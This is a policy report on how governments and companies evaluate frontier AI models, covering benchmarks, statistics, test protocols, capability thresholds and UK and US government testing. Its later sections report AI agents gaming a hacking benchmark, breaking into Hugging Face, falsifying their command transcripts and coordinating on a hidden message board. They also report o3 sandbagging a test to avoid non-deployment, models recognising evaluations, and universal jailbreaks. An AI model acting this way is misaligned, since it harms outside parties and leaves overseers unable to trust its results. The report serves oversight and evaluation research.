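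NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* calls the programme the latest in a portfolio of evaluations, which also includes the tests of facial recognition systems from 2019. A more recent predecessor is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which NIST planned in 2024 and whose pilot it described in a November 2025 report. ARIA tested language models on their own, then had people try to misuse them, and then put them in realistic situations with ordinary users. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew of in advance. AITE only tests models on their own, which makes it easier to repeat for hundreds of tasks, but it can't measure what happens once people use the model.

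### DualChem

The US government's other new benchmark, DualChem, is about national security. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with the government's testing centre, CAISSI. When the two signed a joint research agreement in February 2025, Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

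DualChem has 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts compiled them and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. DualChem asks realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

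Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop reported no score for human chemists, so it's hard to say whether 67% is alarming. A high score is also good news for a drug company but bad news for a security agency.

The other main result was that the models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was also often differed from the experts'. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said they did not find this pattern.

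Answering one ambiguous question isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have good reasons. A weak link between the models' responses and danger as experts judge it, across 600 questions, is more worrying because it suggests that the safeguards respond to something else. FedScoop gave no figure for how weak the link is.

Scale presents DualChem as a way to study how much a novice gains from a model, but the scores it reported are for models answering questions. Zhang and colleagues found in biology that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict the accuracy of a novice using it. DualChem is better evidence of what models know and what they refuse to answer. Scale also has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government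 cares about, though he thought officials should analyse the results and make the decisions.

### When two scores differ

A score of 67% on 600 questions is an estimate with a margin of error. If the questions are a fair sample of a larger pool of similar ones, the usual 95% interval is:

0.67 ± 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.67 ± 0.038

The model's true accuracy on the larger pool could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 71%. If a rival scores 64%, with an interval of about 60% to 68%, the gap between the two scores is 3 points. The margin of error on the gap between two separate scores is larger than the margin on either one, and here it is about 5.4 points. The gap is well within that margin, so an official with only these two scores can't conclude that the rival is worse.

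An official with the full answer sheets can do better, because both models faced the same 600 questions. The first got 402 right and the rival 384. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. Suppose there were 30 questions that only the first model answered correctly and 12 that only the rival did. The margin on the gap is then:

1.96 × √(42 − 18² / 600) / 600 ≈ 0.021

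The gap is now 3 points, give or take 2.1, which is good evidence that the first model is better. If the numbers were 110 and 92, the gap would still be 18 questions, but the margin would be 4.6 points, too wide to show which model is better. An 18-question lead is good evidence only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 85 questions.

Comparing many models also produces false differences. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so even if all thirty were equally good, a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate would report a difference in about 22 pairs. The top-ranked model's score is probably also partly due to luck.

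These margins are for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report* explains that they are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on this exact list of questions. Two models can therefore differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators can narrow the generalized estimate by running each question several times. They can narrow it further with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, but this requires more assumptions.

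Repeated runs also show whether a model is consistent. In NIST's analysis, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic puzzles, but their answers to a given question varied less between runs on the table problems than on the puzzles. For an agency that will run a model thousands of times, consistency matters as much as the average score. After more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, Princeton researchers told NIST that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that evaluators should measure reliability in its own right.

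### How benchmarks go bad

A benchmark is unreliable if its questions have leaked into a model's training data, even when the statistics are good. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data, and researchers found similar contamination with Meta's Llama 2. The essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) uses both cases to show how hard it became to separate real progress from familiarity with the questions.

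Scores also bunch together as models approach a ceiling. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems, on which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the credit and three newer models earned 82.0%, 83.3% and 84.5%. With 99 problems, each score's margin of error could be as much as 7 points, so the benchmark clearly separates the older model from the others but can't rank the top three by their totals.

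Item response theory, a method that also underlies many school examinations, explains why easy questions become useless. In a common version, the chance that a model answers correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information in one answer is a² × P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is greatest when P is 50%. When P is 95%, an answer gives about a fifth as much information.

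*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to tests of dangerous biology and found that many tasks no longer gave useful information about the models. A harder set still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real risks. A government can therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer by dropping the uninformative questions, provided that enough hard ones remain. Epoch AI adds in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that benchmarks for practical laboratory skills are also saturated, but that these omit so much of real laboratory work that a full score is hard to interpret.

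A benchmark can also become less useful once people start aiming for high scores on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and Gasser and co-authors call it the measurement trap. They compare AI testing with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test ended. AI developers compete on benchmark scores, so their whole process of building models adjusts to the tests.

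Among government benchmarks, companies will want high scores on a public table like AITE's but may prefer low scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, especially if a high score brings new duties. Refusing every user does not raise a model's score on the index that Wang and colleagues used, but a developer could still train the model on the particular substances in the test.

Gasser et al. also claim that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is under way, with no human involved. This is too strong for most current benchmarks, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test. The adaptation comes later, when a developer trains the next version, so a government could slow the decay, for example by running a test rarely or changing the questions between versions.

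The practical advice from Gasser and co-authors is more convincing. They want regulators to use several measures that limit one another instead of a single score, and to put an expiry date on every major evaluation framework. They also want an oversight body to watch for signs of decay, such as sudden jumps to the maximum score, or benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. Spotting that last sign requires good evidence about real use, but they cite a NIST report from March 2026 which found that monitoring after release is underdeveloped. At present, a regulator would often have little to compare the scores with.

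### What secrecy buys and costs

AITE and DualChem both use secret data to prevent leaks. Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they get good at those particular questions. Secrecy helps with this, but it doesn't keep scores from reaching a test's maximum. Developers can also still train on similar questions, which is why Gasser and co-authors regard withheld datasets as necessary but insufficient.

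Secret test questions can also lose their secrecy when they are used, because evaluators who reach a model through its developer's online service send the questions to the developer's computers. Wang and colleagues used private laboratory data, but they tested the models through such services, so companies could in principle have kept the questions. Strict contracts can forbid this, and testers can prevent it by running the model on their own machines, if the developer agrees to hand it over.

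The main drawback of keeping test questions private is that outsiders cannot check them for faults. When NIST analysed GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly matched how difficult the questions were for 22 models. Either people and models struggle with different things or some labels are wrong, and anyone can investigate because the questions are public. Epoch AI complains that many developers disclose so little about their biological tests that outsiders cannot know what the tests measure.

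The British government has also used the open approach. Its public library of tests includes the 2,786 questions of ChemBench, according to Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*. Anyone can install them and repeat the test, but any developer can also train on them. Openness is probably worth that drawback for a test of general chemical knowledge, but it is a bad choice for questions about weapons, which might themselves be dangerous to publish.

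Agencies can publish a good deal about a test while keeping its questions secret. For AITE, NIST publishes each test's task, data description and scoring formula. It could also publish a few sample questions and release old questions when it replaces them. Publishing which numbered questions each model got right would let outsiders make the paired comparison described above. On yes-or-no tasks, however, any developer that had kept a record of its model's replies could then work out the answers. Outside reviewers could also inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. In March 2026 NIST announced a research collaboration on testing methods that satisfy developers and data owners as well as scientists who want rigour.

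DualChem is hard for outsiders to check, even though it is not classified. A model's wrong answer could come from a gap in its knowledge or from a badly written question, and mainly Scale, CAISI and the reviewers who helped build the benchmark can check which. The classified cyber benchmark that the US government uses for its covered frontier models is even harder for outsiders to check.

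## Standards for running a test and thresholds for acting on it

Even with good questions, a score depends on how evaluators run the test. NIST's main effort to standardise this is its January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, written mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report from February 2026, urges evaluators to choose a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the January draft and covers elicitation in more depth.

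### What a protocol fixes

A test's protocol covers which questions evaluators include, how they word the instructions, how they query the model and how they score its replies.

Evaluators first need to record exactly which model they tested. Companies that host a model may limit how much text it can take in, or round off its internal numbers to save computing power, so two copies with the same name can differ in ability. The International Network advises evaluators to log the version, the host and all the settings, and to compare a few early results with published scores to check for a degraded copy. Replies vary somewhat between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the host's computers group requests.

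A protocol also has to specify which tools the model can use. A model with internet access may look up the answers to a public benchmark, and some models have disabled the checks in a programming test or found solution files in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off the internet where the task doesn't need it and search the test records for cheating.

Instructions are harder to standardise. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The International Network recommends scoring every model the same way but letting the instructions differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do.

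With this kind of elicitation, if an evaluator tries thirty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, part of that score is due to luck. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to split the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, they might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 145 to tune the prompts and settings, and 50 for the final score, which they would not look at until they finished tuning. However, a score from 50 questions has a much wider margin of error than one from 200. Evaluators with very large question sets can tune on a smaller share.

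The token budget affects test results as much as the prompt does. UK AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. In UK AISI tests described in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

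A test's token budget has no natural upper limit, so a standard should base it on what the potential misusers in question could spend. A criminal with a stolen credit card can afford fewer tokens than a foreign intelligence service.

Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and why, and any attempts to trick the model into bypassing them. Officials need a test without safeguards to learn what a spy agency could do with stolen model files, and a test with safeguards to learn what the public can get from a chatbot.

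### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a task, and a rule requires officials to act once its success rate reaches 50%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Evaluators call this measure pass@10, or pass@k for k attempts. The model passes or fails the 50% threshold depending on which measure the protocol uses:

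| Scoring rule | Result | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 10% | No |
| At least one success in 5 attempts | 41% | No |
| At least one success in 7 attempts | 52% | Yes |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 65% | Yes |
| Success in most of 10 attempts | Under 0.1% | No |

A threshold of "50% success" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the number of attempts and the way to combine them.

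The formula also fails if a model's 10% average comes from always solving the same tasks. Suppose two models each average 10% on a 100-task benchmark. The first has a one-in-ten chance on every task, so after ten attempts at each it will have solved about 65 at least once. The second always solves the same ten tasks and never the others, so extra attempts add nothing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy figures can't distinguish such models, though failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to fix.

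The right measure depends on the decision. An attacker who can easily retry without being noticed needs only one success, so pass@10 is a reasonable measure of that danger. Pass@10 overstates the danger if each failure sets off an alarm. A hospital that wants an AI agent to handle prescriptions needs success nearly every time. NIST's draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. But it treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also found that models' accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while their reliability improved only slightly.

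In one of its series on cyber skills, UK AISI estimates how long a task can be for a model to complete it 80% of the time, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The 80% threshold and the token cap both lower the estimate. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which run to 12 hours, so UK AISI could not determine the models' limits from these tasks.

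Standards also cover what evaluators record and publish. The International Network wants evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, in addition to a score with its margin of error. It also describes preregistering experiments as best practice, meaning that they are written down and approved before evaluators get access to the model. NIST's draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers learned from transcripts of a customer service benchmark that the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores would not have revealed.

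### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A well-run test can still give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately scores below its ability (sandbagging).

Models could recognise many tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

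In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately underperformed on a chemistry test. The model had found documentation indicating that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, and in its reasoning it decided to get some of the questions wrong. The researchers had planted the documentation, so the case shows that a model can deliberately underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

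Because a model can fail a test on purpose, a score below a threshold is weaker evidence about its abilities than a score above it. A model could deliberately fail a test of whether it can take over a network, but it couldn't easily pass one without that ability. In the chemistry experiment, the 50% threshold itself gave o3 a reason to fail.

The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign in a model's written reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how that might affect the result. Evaluators can use other AI models to search large numbers of transcripts for such remarks, after checking these searches against human judgements. Measuring suspicions that a model doesn't write down is still an open research problem. Evaluators could also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A large gap in the scores would suggest that the signs affect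 the result, but a small gap would provide little reassurance if the model could still recognise the test without them.

A model that mistakes the real world for a test can also do harm. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) describes incidents at Anthropic in which the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

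### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a test causing harm began in early July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a software weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model it described as highly persistent, and intended each agent to work alone.

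Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), some tasks were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could exploit the software through the weakness the task named. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They all got software packages from the same internal store, and on 8 July one agent started a message board by creating folders in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

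Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any flag they hadn't obtained by solving the task. Much of their later activity was an attempt to deceive this scorer, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

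The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents discovered that uploading a malicious dataset made the company's server reveal unrelated data, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but thought it would help the other agents.

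The agents also learned to falsify the evidence that evaluators depend on. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands that differed from the ones the agent ran. The cases investigators noticed were small trials, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI chose the dates for the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that, beyond the removals they noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and admitted that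 they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Their account is strong evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how likely other models are to do the same.

Poor protocol was part of the cause. The evaluators could have removed a reason to cheat by checking that every task was solvable, and removed the channel the agents used to organise by giving each agent a separate package store. Wijk and colleagues did not test whether these changes would have been enough.

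### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They drew on NIST's earlier guidance on cyber incidents and on the experience of its testing centre, CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets them out in five stages:

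| Stage | Practices | Related problem in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Trained staff and clear procedures | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate shared a package store |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Agents falsified records of their commands |
| Respond | 5. Preserving and analysing evidence. 6. Shutting down the activity | The attack lasted several days |
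| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Agents had used message boards in training since May |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Informing the public | The attack hit a company outside the test |

The agencies created the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an outside attacker tricked the agent into it.

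Operators should give agents only the access they need, use each test machine only once where possible, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its limits. After an incident, people should check the main facts, with help from AI models from a different family than the one involved. Before restarting, operators should make sure their new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

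The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that the agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a test begins. A list of approved addresses alone would not have prevented the July message board, because the package store was a service the agents were supposed to use. The advice to monitor several layers of the system and assume agents will find gaps is more relevant to that failure.

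In TechRadar, an executive of the security firm Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote the practices for AI laboratories and neglected the outsiders who are harmed. He or she counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and cites long delays, including the 84 days OpenAI took to notify Australia of a breach. The criticism is partly fair. The agencies did recommend notifying affected parties, including those that were not the final target, but they offer little advice on how potential victims should protect themselves, a subject in which Mitiga has a commercial interest.

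The practices themselves are not binding on companies. In the National Law Review article, lawyers who advise companies on such matters predict that the practices will still be used to judge whether a company acted reasonably.

### Counting computation or measuring ability

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds for AI models on training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold in the EU's AI Act as 10²⁵ operations. The repealed federal threshold was 10²⁶. California used the same figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025.

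A developer can estimate its position before training starts. For many language models, a rough formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

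The case for compute thresholds rests on their predictability. Compute is measurable, and large amounts require expensive hardware that is hard to hide. A compute figure also doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill, the number of attempts or the model's effort, so a model can't get under the threshold by sandbagging. Small developers can know without testing that a rule doesn't apply to them.

But training compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers can arrange their training to stay just under a threshold, and they keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take only 10²⁵ a little over three years later. Further training after the main run can also add abilities with little extra compute. Training compute also leaves out the compute spent when people use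 the model. In The Last Ones, the same model fails with a small token budget and may succeed with a large one.

Capability thresholds address the danger more directly. A test of hacking skill can flag a small model that is unusually good at hacking without flagging a large one that isn't. Repeating the test can also detect improvements from later training.

A capability threshold has all the weaknesses of the test behind it. Officials get a result only once there is a model to test, when the developer has already spent most of the money. Different evaluators may put the same model on different sides of the threshold, as in the example of the 10% model. A model can also pass falsely if evaluators do too little to elicit its capabilities or if it deliberately underperforms. Good tests are expensive, and the best models become too capable for them, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did for UK AISI's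 shorter tasks.

Compute and capability thresholds work better together, with officials using compute to choose which models to examine and capability to decide what to do about them. This approach would still miss a small but dangerous model. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would pair any trigger with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for major changes after training, and incident reports. She would also consider how widely a company plans to release the model, and let officials update the criteria. These additions would make the rule more complicated, and officials could update it unpredictably.

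### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

The US government chose a capability threshold for its June 2026 order on AI and security. Section 3(a) of the text published by the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term further, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model dangerous only in chemistry would not qualify.

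The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, designating particular models, or both. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats the NSA director's decision as final and stresses that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST.

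Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may choose to submit it for a review of up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company that declines the review still can't refuse the label, or see or contest the benchmark.

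### Whether developers can foresee a secret threshold

De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review that model. She wants officials to publish the categories of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure, while keeping technical details secret. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

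The order lets developers ask for an answer while a model is still in development, which could spare them from having to predict it, and it provides for officials to share assessments with them. But it sets no deadline for an answer and leaves the sharing to officials' judgement. Even a prompt answer covers only one model, so it doesn't help a company plan the next one.

Supporters of secrecy can also argue that publishing the threshold would help hostile states and let developers train their models to score just below it. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to withhold broad categories such as "finds and exploits unknown weaknesses without human help", since foreign governments can already guess that the NSA cares about such abilities.

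A third reply is that the designation hardly matters if everything after it is voluntary. That is less reassuring after the government's 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, which relied on separate powers and shut off access for 19 days. A company might reasonably worry that a designation would make such treatment more likely, although nothing in section 3 provides for it.

De Mooy's objection is strongest against the secrecy of the categories and the procedure. Her demand for prediction before training ends is harder to meet, because even with a published capability threshold, nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until they test it. Her proposed public screen, based on compute or capability, would at least let developers know early that a review was likely. Publishing the protocol would also help, because a company that knew the number of attempts, the token budget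 and the scoring rule could run a similar test without seeing the classified questions.

### Whether the NSA should be both rule-maker and judge

The second objection comes from Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. An error in the benchmark, such as too small a token budget, could then affect every designation.

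Many regulators both write rules and apply them, but they generally publish those rules and allow appeals, and the order provides for neither. The NSA has a strong practical claim to the role, since few organisations know as much about real cyber attacks. The order requires the director to consult other agencies, and three departments share responsibility for developing the process, but consultation among agencies isn't an independent check, particularly when all of them answer to the same president.

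Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are nonprofit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

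The proposal would probably catch more technical mistakes than the current arrangement. It would do less to limit political pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre that depends on the department for its income might hesitate to embarrass it. Testing the same model separately at two centres would further reduce the risk of error, and a disagreement between them would show that the result depends on the protocol. Restraining a determined government would also require Congress or an inspector general to see the assessors' findings, including those that the NSA director overruled.

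## Governments testing models themselves

The best-documented government testers of frontier models are UK AISI and the American centre, CAISSI, which did most of its published work under its earlier name, CAISI. Neither can compel a company to take part, so they need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and what they can conclude depends on what the developer gives them.

### From agreement to report

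The American agreements are memoranda of understanding, which state both sides' intentions and are usually not legally binding. They cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Testers don't need an agreement for open-weight models, because the developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the models.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. They may use the same online service as customers, or a version of the model without its safeguards.

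Tests that use secret information, such as tests of a model's weapons knowledge, require people with security clearance. If a developer's engineers have no clearance, officials can't show them the questions their model answered too well and can only describe the problem in general terms, which can make it harder to fix.

Testers usually have limited time with a model. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published results on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the company hosted the model. Longer tasks make the time shortage worse. In a British test published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to succeed once, so ten such runs in a row would take about 18 days. Testers with enough computers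 can run the attempts in parallel, but they also need time to improve the tools and instructions a model works with. When UK AISI spent two weeks doing this for one model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

The testers send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. The developer can often fix a flaw in the safeguards, for example by retraining a filter. An unwelcome capability is harder to remove from a finished model, so finding one mostly affects decisions about who should get access and with what protections.

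Finally, the government publishes the results, shares them privately or keeps them to itself. Until December 2025, UK AISI mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### What each level of access shows

| What the tester gets | What the results can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | What customers can get from the model, and how well its safeguards resist tricks | How capable the model is behind its refusals |
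| Published parameters | What anyone with enough computers can do, including people who strip out the safeguards | What skilled users might add later |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Roughly the most the model can do with the tester's tools and budget | What ordinary customers can get |
| Internal information, such as the model's reasoning, its internal activity and how the developer trained it | Why the model scored as it did, and whether it may have held back | How it will behave in situations that nobody tested |

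Testers who only ask a model's public version harmful questions will underestimate what a determined user could get from it. UK AISI's testers therefore pose as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into breaking its developer's rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

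The effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards is a better guide to their strength. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes, using a publicly known trick. Six months later, with a model from another company or generation, experts needed a new kind of attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects novices would need far longer in both cases.

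A ranking alone can mislead readers when it mixes levels of access. In the Kimi K3 test, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This made the comparison of ability fair, and Kimi K3 scored well behind. But public users of the American models face safeguards that Kimi K3's users don't, so the difference in what the public can do with the models is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

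Internal information helps most with detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. UK AISI has tried two detection methods. Monitors read what the model writes, including its reasoning. Probes look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, so only testers with access to that activity can use them. On small models, the probes worked well regardless of task difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate on harder tasks. Both did worse on a larger model with a more complex task. By the end of 2025, the institute had seen models sandbag when told to, but had not caught one doing so on its own.

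### The American agreements

The American centre announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the results of both tests became public. According to MeriTalk, the centre later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements "ongoing" in May 2026.

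On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The number is a poor measure of how much testing took place, because the announcement didn't list the evaluations, and an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon's run of a public benchmark to weeks of expert probing. The announcement does show that several companies had been willing to hand over models before release.

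The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on 12 May. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order on AI and cyber security. Testing continued, but Transformer described the centre as only peripherally involved in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT 5.6, as it had been in the export controls on Anthropic's models.

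### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's best-known published evaluations since 2025 concern models from China. In its first study of DeepSeek's models, CAISI concluded that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in four fields. The figures below are the percentage of tasks solved on five of those benchmarks.

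| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
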